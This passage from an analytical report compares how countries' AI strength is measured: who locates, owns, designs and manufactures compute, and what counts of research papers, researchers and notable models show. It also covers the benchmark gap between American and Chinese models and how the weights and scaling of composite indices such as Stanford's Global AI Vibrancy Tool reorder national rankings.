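American dominance is slightly greater when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch tracked purchases since 2022 of chips from five designers, which does not capture every owner. The 71 percent also excludes other large American owners such as xAI, so the share held by all American companies must be higher.

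Ownership matters because a government can give orders to its own companies wherever their machines are. American law, for example, can oblige a cloud company to hand over data that it stores abroad. In the Emirates, a local company, G42, is building the Abu Dhabi campus but will operate it with several American partners, and OpenAI is to use the Stargate site. The Emirati government could close the site, and the American government could stop new chips from reaching it. If all the plans succeed, the Emirates will be among the leading countries by computing power on their territory, but they will rank much lower by ownership and will not rank at all by chip design.

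Hosting data centres also makes a country a target. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Emirates on 1 March 2026. Iran later threatened to destroy Stargate UAE.

Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Google owned about a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but Google DeepMind probably used less than half of that. Epoch AI thinks that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A large national total may therefore include many chips that are not used for frontier models. When one American company rents chips from another, the American total does not change, but renting in Johor moves compute from one country's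 total to another's.

AI compute is concentrated in the fewest countries when it is counted by who designed the chips. Nvidia supplied over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and two other American companies, Google and Amazon, supplied much of the remainder. Huawei had a small but growing share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. This happened after tighter American controls interrupted official Nvidia exports. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia worldwide in 2026.

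### Who controls production

A chip shortage has made control over manufacturing more valuable. According to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, because new factories take years to build. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a country that couldn't buy new chips while everyone else did would lose about two thirds of its share of the world total in a year, even if all its old chips kept running.

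Taiwan has the most important chokepoint. It is not on Stanford HAI's list of the fifteen countries with the most data centres, and it has no leading AI chip designer or large cloud company. Yet the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes virtually every leading AI chip. Epoch AI tracks three scarce components, and TSMC produces two of them: the advanced silicon wafers that contain the chips' circuits, and the packaging that joins those circuits to memory. Taiwan could therefore stop the growth of nearly everyone's compute, even though it is a minor actor by the other three measures.

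Taiwan would find it difficult to use this power deliberately. Halting all shipments would ruin its most valuable company and hurt the United States, on which it relies for arms. It would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. Halting shipments only to some customers is more realistic, but so far Washington has mostly decided which customers are cut off. After new American rules in November 2026, TSMC and its South Korean competitor Samsung began to pause shipments to Chinese customers including ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. TSMC has also been making chips in the United States since 2025. As that production grows, less of the supply will come from Taiwan's territory, though TSMC will still own the factories.

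South Korea is strong in the third scarce component, high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two of the three leading makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American. Obtaining this memory is a serious obstacle for China. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign supplies Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. South Korea cannot impose such a shortage alone as long as Micron is willing to sell, but the United States would find it hard to impose one without South Korean help. South Korea's position in memory is a much better reason to call it a major actor than the unbuilt data centre that put it fourth in TRG Datacenters' ranking.

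The Netherlands is one step further back in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on to print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, though some experts think chipmakers could produce advanced chips without it, at a considerable loss of efficiency. A Dutch refusal to sell would work slowly, because existing factories could keep using the machines they have. It would mainly stop a country from building new factories.

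Keeping ASML's machines out of China requires Dutch consent, but the policy came largely from the United States. The US has pressed for limits on ASML's sales to China, as UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* mentions, and the machines contain American parts.

### The sovereign share

Clancy and Naugle propose a formula for how far a country depends on others:

sovereign share = sovereign compute ÷ total compute available to the country

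They measure both in zettaFLOPS. One zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations a second, or about 250,000 H100s at the chip's highest advertised rate. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. They also apply it to frontier models, dividing a country's own models in each generation by all the models available to it.

The idea comes from air power. A country may fly excellent foreign aircraft, but it relies on the seller if it cannot design and build its own. It can also lose access to an airfield someone else owns.

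The formula measures independence rather than strength. Suppose a country controls 250,000 H100s and rents another 750,000 abroad, giving it 4 zettaFLOPS in total and a sovereign share of 0.25. If the foreign owners cut it off, its share rises to 1 while its compute falls by three quarters. A country with one small cluster and no foreign suppliers would also score 1. Clancy and Naugle avoid this problem by measuring national power separately, using total compute and the number of frontier models.

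They call the measure notional, and anyone calculating it would first have to decide which compute counts as sovereign. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that about a fifth of China's compute is remote, which gives a share of 0.8 by territory. In clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, a third is remote, so the share falls to about 0.67. It would be lower still if only Chinese-designed chips counted. The Abu Dhabi campus would score 1 by territory and 0 by design. Even the United States would score close to 1 on location, ownership and design but very low on manufacturing, because nearly all its chips come from TSMC.

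### Compute as an input

Compute is only an input, and a country can do more or less with the same number of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's, but finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If compute triples every year, a sixteenfold gap equals about two and a half years of growth. The customs data suggest a ratio nearer seven to one, or almost two years. Either estimate alone would suggest that China is much further behind than it is.

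Efficiency explains part of the difference. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. All the compute that ChinaTalk credited to China in April 2026 could do that much work in about an hour. The figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which may have taken many more chip-hours, but it shows that training a strong model can use a small fraction of a country's compute. Chinese developers can also avoid repeating some of the work by training on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation.

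Smuggling and remote access make a country's official chip supply an even less reliable guide to what its developers can do. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by UA.News, expected remote access to provide about 24 percent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later. That forecast predates the November rules, which require a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents.

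Defenders of the compute criterion can reply that China still depends on the American supply chain when it uses these routes, since smuggled and rented chips are mostly American designs. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. China could obtain such chips only by renting or smuggling them. If the analysis is right, the gap between the two countries' models is small partly because enforcement is weak, and Washington could widen it. ChinaTalk calculates that each additional 10 percent of China's rented compute that the new rules block would delay its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay depends on enforcement and on how broadly officials interpret an exemption for recommendation systems. It would be shorter for models than for compute,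 because of distillation and the possible theft of weights.

Efficient methods narrow the gap between countries less than they seem to, since American developers can use the same methods on far more chips. A country also needs compute to run a model for millions of people, however it obtained the model. Counting H100-equivalents may understate the leader's advantage. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure takes account of memory and the connections between chips, so countries with the newest hardware gain more than their share of raw compute suggests.

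The commercial results fit this reply. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although their models are only months behind. Many of them give their best models away, which must account for some of the difference. But compute seems a better guide to which country can serve the most customers than to which has the best model.

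## Research, talent and leading models

Analysts use chip counts to estimate what a country could do in AI, and counts of research papers, leading researchers and AI models to assess what it has achieved. Researchers are strictly another input, like chips, but analysts usually identify them by the papers and software they have produced. For all three measures of achievement, analysts must decide which country gets the credit, and that decision can move a country from near the bottom of a ranking to the top.

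### Papers and citations

China publishes the most AI research. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in English for 2024, of which China had 17.8 percent, Europe 11.1 percent, India 7.6 percent and the United States 7.3 percent. It counts each paper once for every country where an author has an affiliation, so a paper with nine authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution adds as much to China's total as to America's.

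Stanford HAI could not assign 39 percent of the papers to any country because the database lacked the authors' institutions. That share is almost four times the gap between China and the United States. It jumped in 2024, probably because the database changed. In the same year, America's share of papers fell by 3 percentage points while its share of citations hardly changed, so missing records may explain some of the apparent decline.

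Counting papers also gives a routine paper as much weight as one that changes the field. India published slightly more papers than the United States in 2024, but had only 4 of the year's 100 most-cited papers, compared with 46 from the United States.

China does much better than India on this test. It had 41 of the 100 most-cited papers, up from 33 in 2021, while the American number fell from 64. The average Chinese paper is still cited less than the average European or American one. Dividing each region's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.8 for Europe, 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China. The objection is therefore right about China's lead in total output, but China would still rank near the top if analysts counted only the most influential work.

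The contrast is wider for patents. China received 74 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024, and the United States received 12 percent. But American patents received 52 percent of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, and Chinese patents received 30 percent. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country. With a list of only 100 papers, country counts can change sharply from year to year. Australia went from 2 papers to 14 in a single year.

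When analysts use papers and citations to compare actors in an AI race, secrecy is a bigger problem than the volume of papers. Papers and citations measure open science, which rivals can also read. Companies made more than 90 percent of the notable models released in 2025, but they produced only six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large their leading models are or how long they trained them.

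### Where researchers come from and where they work

China's share of leading AI researchers depends on whether analysts count them by origin or by workplace. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, took a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and traced their 675 authors. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that, by this measure, 29 percent came from China, 20 percent from the United States and 17 percent from Europe. By workplace, the United States had 59 percent, China 11 percent and Europe 10 percent.

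Analysts can assign a researcher to a country by first degree, doctorate, workplace or birthplace, and these can give different answers. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, then returned to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He counts for China by first degree and current workplace, but for the United States by doctorate. The Paulson Institute's data uses first degree rather than birthplace, so a person born in India who took a first degree in California would count as American.

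The share of researchers working in China has grown. When the Paulson Institute repeated the study with NeurIPS 2022, 28 percent of the researchers worked at Chinese institutions and 42 percent at American ones. Nearly half of the authors had taken their first degree in China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* adds that people of American or Chinese origin made up 75 percent of the top researchers at American institutions, up from 58 percent in 2019. The United States therefore relies increasingly on researchers from its main rival, which is a weakness only if they leave or stop coming.

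Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in the 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. Yang was one of the ten, and his company now has the highest-scoring Chinese model, but a headcount counts his departure the same as anyone else's.

The sample also excludes people who never went abroad. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. This supports Sheehan and Zhuang's suspicion that the United States is better at keeping Chinese researchers than at attracting new ones.

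Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks talent will do little to change the gap between American and Chinese models in the near future. Chinese laboratories struggle to recruit in the United States because they pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. That could support the opposite conclusion, because DeepSeek's models were only months behind. Either way, a country's total number of researchers is a poor guide to how good its best model will be.

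Newer data cover more people but omit China. Stanford HAI reports figures from Zeki, a data company that identifies people by their papers, datasets and models. In 2025 the United States had about 220,500 of these authors and inventors, India 50,500, Germany 48,500, Britain 34,400 and Canada 31,500. The net inflow to the United States fell from an average of 325 people a month in 2022 to about 26 in 2025.

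### Notable models

Counts of models come closer to what most people mean by leading in AI. The usual source is Epoch AI, whose database contains more than 3,700 models. Epoch calls a model notable if it meets at least one of five criteria: many citations, a large training cost, significant use, a state-of-the-art result or historical importance. Fewer than a third of the models in the database qualify. Researchers choose the notable models by hand, so the list is not a complete count.

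Using this database, Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong have one each. One company, LG, developed four of the five South Korean models.

Epoch AI defines "frontier" models more narrowly than "notable" ones. A frontier model must have ranked among the top five by training compute when it was released, and only 138 models in the database have ever qualified. This definition suits a study of very large training runs, but it would exclude an efficient model such as DeepSeek's R1, as the 10²⁶ FLOP test does.

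Analysts also use different rules for assigning models to countries. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so it may count a model more than once. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses the location of the authors' primary organisation. Neither rule depends on who owns the organisation, although ownership matters a great deal for Britain's count.

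### The case of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Analysts will credit its Gemini models to Britain if they go by the laboratory's location, and to the United States if they go by the owner's nationality. If they go by where the authors work, they may credit both countries.

Stanford HAI credits Google, including DeepMind, with 12 notable models in 2025, but credits Britain with only one. This suggests that nearly all of DeepMind's models counted only for the United States, even though Stanford HAI's stated rule allows double counting. If Britain had also been credited with all of Google's models, its total could have been as high as 13, and it would have ranked third, ahead of South Korea.

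The same ambiguity affects claims about which country leads. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Yet Epoch's underlying data label Google DeepMind as both American and British, and DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released a month later. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in mid-November 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Britain had the top-ranked model that week if models are assigned to countries by the laboratory's location, but its best model was far from the top if they are assigned by ownership.

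Ownership is the better way to assign a laboratory to a country when listing possible leaders, because Google controls DeepMind's money and chips. Location matters more when listing countries that could delay a leader, since Britain can regulate DeepMind's work in London and decides which foreign researchers may move there. But Britain's power to delay Google is probably modest, because Google could move much of that work to California.

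### Distance from the frontier

A count of models gives a country as much credit for its tenth-best model as for its best. Analysts who care about the lead therefore compare each country's best model with the best in the world. They can express the distance in points or in months:

score gap = the world's best score − the country's best score

time gap = the date of the country's best model − the date when the world's best first reached the same score

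The time gap between countries is harder to measure because scores jump when new models are released, and two models rarely have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three solutions. An analyst can use the release date of the leading country's model that scored just above the follower's, which makes the gap look too short, or the one just below, which makes it look too long. The blogger prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and measure the time between the lines.

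The choice of comparison model makes a large difference for DeepSeek's R1, which came out on 20 January 2025 and scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index. In Epoch AI's frontier series, the nearest model above it is OpenAI's o1, which scored about 143 and came out on 17 December 2024. The nearest below is OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored about 137 and came out on 12 September 2024. R1 was therefore about one month behind when compared with o1, and more than four months behind when compared with o1-mini. A straight line between the two OpenAI models gives a lag of about three months.

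Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. A given gap in points equals fewer months when progress is faster, so a country can get closer in months without narrowing the gap in points. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points a year, and at that rate a gap of 8 points would have equalled almost seven months. In 2026, Epoch AI found the same average gap of 8 points between closed models and the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, but it corresponded to only four months.

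### The standings in late 2026

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026) makes it possible to compare several countries on one scale. Version 5, introduced on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The scores below are from late October and November:

| Country | Best model with a score | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
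| United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| Britain, if DeepMind counts as British | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 15 |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 18 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 39 |

France's score comes from Raschka (2026), who records the index in a gallery of model designs. Mistral Large 4 did best on office work, with about 41, and worst on science, with 13. France is further behind China than China is behind the United States. If DeepMind counts as British, Britain moves ahead of China.

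China's position on this index worsened sharply within months. In July, Artificial Analysis found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 within three points of the leading American model. The gap was also three points on the last release of version 4, but 12 on version 5. No new model caused that change. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and 46 on the new one.

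One possible reason is that 60 percent of version 5 depends on private questions or answers, so developers have less chance to train their models on the tests. The new version also gives more weight to scientific tasks, where Kimi is weak. In one scientific test, Kimi passed 34 percent of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 63 percent. But Kimi beat every other model on one of the nine tests, which measures how well models complete command-line tasks, so the overall gap depends on which skills an analyst considers important.

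China also trails on other tests, including SuperCLUE, which is made for a Chinese audience. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.62 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 in SuperCLUE's November ranking. American test designers are therefore probably not the main cause of the gap.

The gap is much smaller on Arena. Its best-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 20th in mid-November with 1,487 points, 39 behind Gemini 4 Carbon. The formula for such ratings puts the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model at 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in points. A difference of 39 gives about 56 percent, so voters would prefer Kimi's answer in about 44 of 100 comparisons. Many people might not notice that China is behind when they ask everyday questions, though they probably would on difficult scientific work.

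Percentages can make such gaps look even smaller. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) judged that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. Arena's 39-point gap in November was also only 2.6 percent of the leader's rating. But the zero point of these ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the percentage without changing who wins, so the expected share of votes describes the gap better.

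Estimates in months also need care. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi matched an American model 93 days after that model's release. Those 93 days equal China's distance from the frontier only if the American model was the best in the world at release. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that found a gap of six to seven months, close to the longer-run average.

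These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. A developer may be holding back something better, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos. The measure also doesn't reflect how many good developers a country has. In early 2026, Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* reported Microsoft's estimate that China was 5.3 months behind the frontier and South Korea 5.9. The two countries look almost equal on this measure, although China had six times as many notable models in 2025.

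### Microsoft's seven countries

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found in late 2025 that only the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel had a model among the world's top 200. This is a generous standard for being near the frontier, since the 200th-best model may be far from the best. Microsoft placed China directly after the United States, which suggests that it credited Gemini to its American owner and ranked Britain by other models.

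A more recent edition, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 percent, although it is not one of the seven countries counted as model-makers. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis, lists the Emirates, France and South Korea as notable contributors after the United States and China. The Emirates is among the heaviest users of AI, but whether it counts as a model-maker therefore depends on where the analyst sets the threshold.

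### Strong in research, weak in models

Britain, Canada and India all have many AI researchers and few notable models. Stanford HAI's figures show how little the two measures agree:

| Country | Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46 | 220,520 | 50 |
| Britain | 9 | 34,370 | 1 |
| Canada | 5 | 31,450 | 1 |
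| India | 4 | 50,460 | not listed |
| South Korea | not listed | 5,960 | 5 |

South Korea had five times as many notable models as Canada but less than a fifth as many researchers, so the size of the workforce can't account for the difference. A more likely explanation is that South Korea has large industrial companies willing to pay for training runs, while Canada's Cohere is a much smaller firm.

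Britain's count of leading models is low partly because analysts credit DeepMind's models to the United States. To have a leading model under its own control, Britain would need new sources of money and chips more than new researchers.

India's weakness is harder to attribute to how analysts count. In Zeki's data, which exclude China, India has more identified researchers than any country except the United States, but it has few of the most influential papers and is not among Microsoft's seven countries. Emigration of established researchers explains little of this, since the net loss in 2025 was about 17 people a month from a pool of more than 50,000. More of India's best people leave earlier, to study abroad. In the NeurIPS sample from 2019, 11 percent of the researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in India.

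The tests may also understate what Indian developers achieve. Raschka notes that the Artificial Analysis index relies mainly on English text, so working unusually well in Hindi or Tamil would do little to raise a model's score. Such a model could matter a great deal in a race for customers, given India's large population, but it would be much weaker evidence that India could compete for the lead in frontier AI.

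## Composite rankings and the effect of their weights

India has more identified AI researchers than Britain but fewer notable models, so their order depends on which measure is used. Analysts who want one overall ranking usually build a composite index, in which they put many indicators on a single scale and add them up with weights they choose. CINC and the scores of Schwab and colleagues work this way.

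### Building an index

Analysts first choose which countries to rank. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which Stanford relaunched in 2024, covers 36. It measures "vibrancy", which *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. Taiwan is not among the 36, so it has no rank despite its chip factories.

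The 2024 version of Stanford's ranking had 42 indicators in eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. Stanford wanted to include the percentage of businesses using AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. The infrastructure pillar had four indicators: semiconductor exports, the number of supercomputers, their total speed, and internet speed. The supercomputer figures came from the Top500, a list that owners join voluntarily, so they leave out many of the private clusters where companies train frontier models.

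The analyst then has to make papers, dollars and supercomputers comparable. Stanford uses a method called min-max scaling:

scaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Under min-max scaling, the best country on each indicator scores 100 and the worst scores 0. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country had none, the United States would score 100 and China about 12. For 2025, Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026) gives $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China. China's score would fall to about 4, although its investment had risen by about 60 percent. Scoring by rank would have given China 97 in 2023, because it came second of 36 countries. Ranking discards the distances between countries that min-max scaling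 preserves, so the choice of method can matter as much as any weight.

Min-max scores also depend on which countries are in the sample, since adding a country with an extreme value shifts the other countries' scores. This is a risk for any index that adds countries, such as *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), a ranking of AI governance that grew from 14 countries to 40.

The last step is to weight and add. Stanford does this twice, once within each pillar and once across the pillars:

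pillar score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

index = (W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W₈p₈) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + W₈)

Here each x is a scaled indicator, each p is a pillar score, and w and W are weights from 0 to 10. Equal weights would favor indicators in pillars that have few of them. The diversity pillar had a single indicator, on gender equality among AI workers, while research and development had 13. If all pillars had equal weight, and all indicators within each pillar did too, gender equality would make up 12.5 percent of the index and notable models less than 1 percent.

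Stanford asked four senior members of its team to propose weights and used the median for each pillar and indicator. They thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave both a lower weight because the data covered some countries much better than others. A low weight in this index can therefore mean that a topic is unimportant or hard to measure. Users who disagree can change the weights with sliders on the website.

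When a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford uses the median of all the countries. Five of the 42 indicators relied on data from LinkedIn, which closed its last app in mainland China in 2023, so some of China's scores may be this median rather than its own figures.

### Totals, rates and population

Stanford's main ranking mixes totals with rates and is not adjusted for population. Investment is a total, so it favours large countries, while the rate of AI hiring and the concentration of AI talent in the workforce do not depend on a country's size. As a result, Luxembourg came third in economic competitiveness on 2023 data, with 26.25 points to China's 27.09. On 2024 data, it was twelfth in the overall ranking, one place above France and three above Germany.

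A separate option does divide by population. On 2023 data, it put Luxembourg first with 46.84 and Singapore second with 43.72, while the United States scored 27.29. Patents show a similar effect. South Korea has 14.31 AI patents per 100,000 people, about twice China's figure and three times the American one, according to OhmyNews' *영국·프랑스도 제쳤다... 한국, '주목할 만한 AI 모델' 보유국 세계 3위* (2026). Per-capita figures help in judging how well a country uses the people it has, but they are a poor guide to who could lead in frontier models, which depends more on total resources.

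### How Britain lost third place

The 2024 version, based on 2023 data, gave the United States 70.06 points, China 40.17, Britain 27.21 and India 25.54. Measures other than research helped Britain reach third place. It scored 60.21 on policy, governance and public engagement, close to the American 63.14, but no more than about 17 on innovation. Its parliament mentioned AI more often than any other in the sample. It also had the most AI study programmes, though it must have helped that Stanford counted only those taught in English.

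The next release put India third with 21.59, behind the United States with 78.60 and China with 36.95. Britain dropped to fifth. It used data for 2024, but Stanford had also changed the index. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "streamlined indicator set". According to AI Spectrum India, Stanford cut the scoring indicators from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity indicators into a single talent pillar, leaving seven pillars.

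The two causes can be separated because Stanford also applied the new method to 2023. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reports the revised ranks for that year:

| Country | 2023 data, old method | 2023 data, new method | 2024 data, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4th | 7th | 3rd |
| Britain | 3rd | 6th | 5th |

The revision moved both countries down three places, and the new data then moved India up four and Britain up one. Britain therefore lost third place entirely because of the revision. India's rise came from the new data, and comparing only the two published rankings understates it. Part of the revision's effect may come from corrected 2023 figures rather than the shorter list of indicators. The loss of a separate education pillar, where Britain had been strong, plausibly explains some of Britain's fall.

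Scores from the two releases are not comparable at all. India's fell by four points while its rank improved.

India ranked first for AI skills and hiring, and second for both software projects on GitHub and how favourably people discuss AI on social media, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026). These results suggest a large and enthusiastic software industry, but they have little to do with training frontier models. The hiring indicator in the 2024 version compared each year with the one before, so it could change quickly. Fattorini and colleagues warned that one unusual value could distort a country's rank for a year, and planned to offer three- or five-year averages. Stanford HAI intends to update the tool by the end of 2026, which will test whether India's rise lasts.

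### Reversing second and third place

An invented example shows how weights alone can change a ranking. Suppose three countries have the following scores out of 100 for compute, research and policy:

| Country | Compute | Research | Policy | Index with equal weights | Index if compute counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| B | 5 | 75 | 100 | 60.0 | 46.3 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

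With equal weights, B is comfortably second. C overtakes B once compute has more than about 45 percent of the weight, assuming the other two indicators share the rest equally. Someone comparing how countries prepare for AI could defend equal weights, while someone asking who could train a frontier model could defend giving compute half the weight.

A's first place is much safer. B could take it only if policy had more than about 73 percent of the weight, again with the rest shared equally. Readers learn more from testing many sets of weights this way than from a single ranking. On 2023 data, the United States led all three of Stanford's sub-indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness and policy, so it would lead any weighted average of them. China was second in the first two but behind Britain in policy, so its second place overall depends on policy not getting too much weight.

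### Sums, products and minimums

Weights cannot fix a problem that comes from adding. In a sum, strength in one area always makes up for weakness in another, and the weights only set the rate of exchange. Country B has almost no compute, but under equal weights its excellent policy lifts it above C. Yet a government cannot train a model on legislation. An index that treats the inputs as necessary would multiply them instead, and take a root to return to the original scale:

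geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3)

A stricter analyst could take the minimum, so that a country is only as strong as its weakest input. With the same invented scores, both methods put C well ahead of B:

| Country | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0 | 89.6 | 80 |
| B | 60.0 | 33.5 | 5 |
| C | 50.0 | 49.3 | 40 |

If B lost its remaining compute, its average would fall from 60.0 to 58.3, but its geometric mean and minimum would drop to zero.

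Whether that is fair depends on whether B can get compute elsewhere, as Chinese companies do by renting chips in Malaysia. Lacking an input puts an actor out of the race if nobody will supply it, or if a rival can cut off the suppliers. The geometric mean is therefore more convincing for a race between hostile states than for ordinary commerce.

Multiplication also fits badly with min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country on each indicator a zero. In a product of 42 indicators, the country with the slowest internet would score zero overall. An analyst could replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the score. If B had no compute, a floor of 1 would give it a geometric mean of 19.6, and a floor of 10 would give it 42.2. The United Nations has used a geometric mean in its Human Development Index since 2010, but that index has only three components (health, education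 and income) and fixes their lower limits in advance. In AI, the method makes most sense for the handful of inputs that every frontier developer needs. Using the minimum also relies on one figure, so a single error can decide a country's rank.

None of these methods works well for states whose importance comes from controlling a chokepoint. The Netherlands placed only 22nd in Stanford's ranking on 2024 data, despite ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Averaging a country's scores dilutes an advantage like that, and taking the lowest score ignores it. An index of which countries can delay a leader would have to use each country's highest score and count only things that are hard to get elsewhere.

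### A Chinese index

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and Peking University have produced a Global AI Innovation Index for seven years. Their 2026 edition covers 46 countries and uses 41 indicators, which they group into five dimensions: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, gives the results for 2025, and 郜 (2025) gives those for 2024, the same year as Stanford's latest ranking:

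| Index | Data for | United States | China | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2024 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 21.59 (India) |
| Chinese index | 2024 | 77.97 | 58.01 | not stated |
| Chinese index | 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | about 40 |

Both indices rank the United States first and China second, and their American scores for 2024 differ by less than a point. Their Chinese scores differ more, at less than half the American score in one index and about three quarters in the other. Bias towards each institution's own country cannot explain the order of the top two, because the Chinese index has never ranked China first, and Stanford's 2024 version ranked China first for 2017.

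The two rankings also show different trends. In the Chinese index, the American lead shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 and then 17.95, whereas Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) described China as falling behind. Part of the difference must come from the choice of indicators. According to 刘, China narrowed the gap by more than ten points on each of several indicators, including AI patents per person and activity in open-source projects, but the gap in venture capital widened. An index that gives investment more weight will therefore show China catching up more slowly, or not at all.

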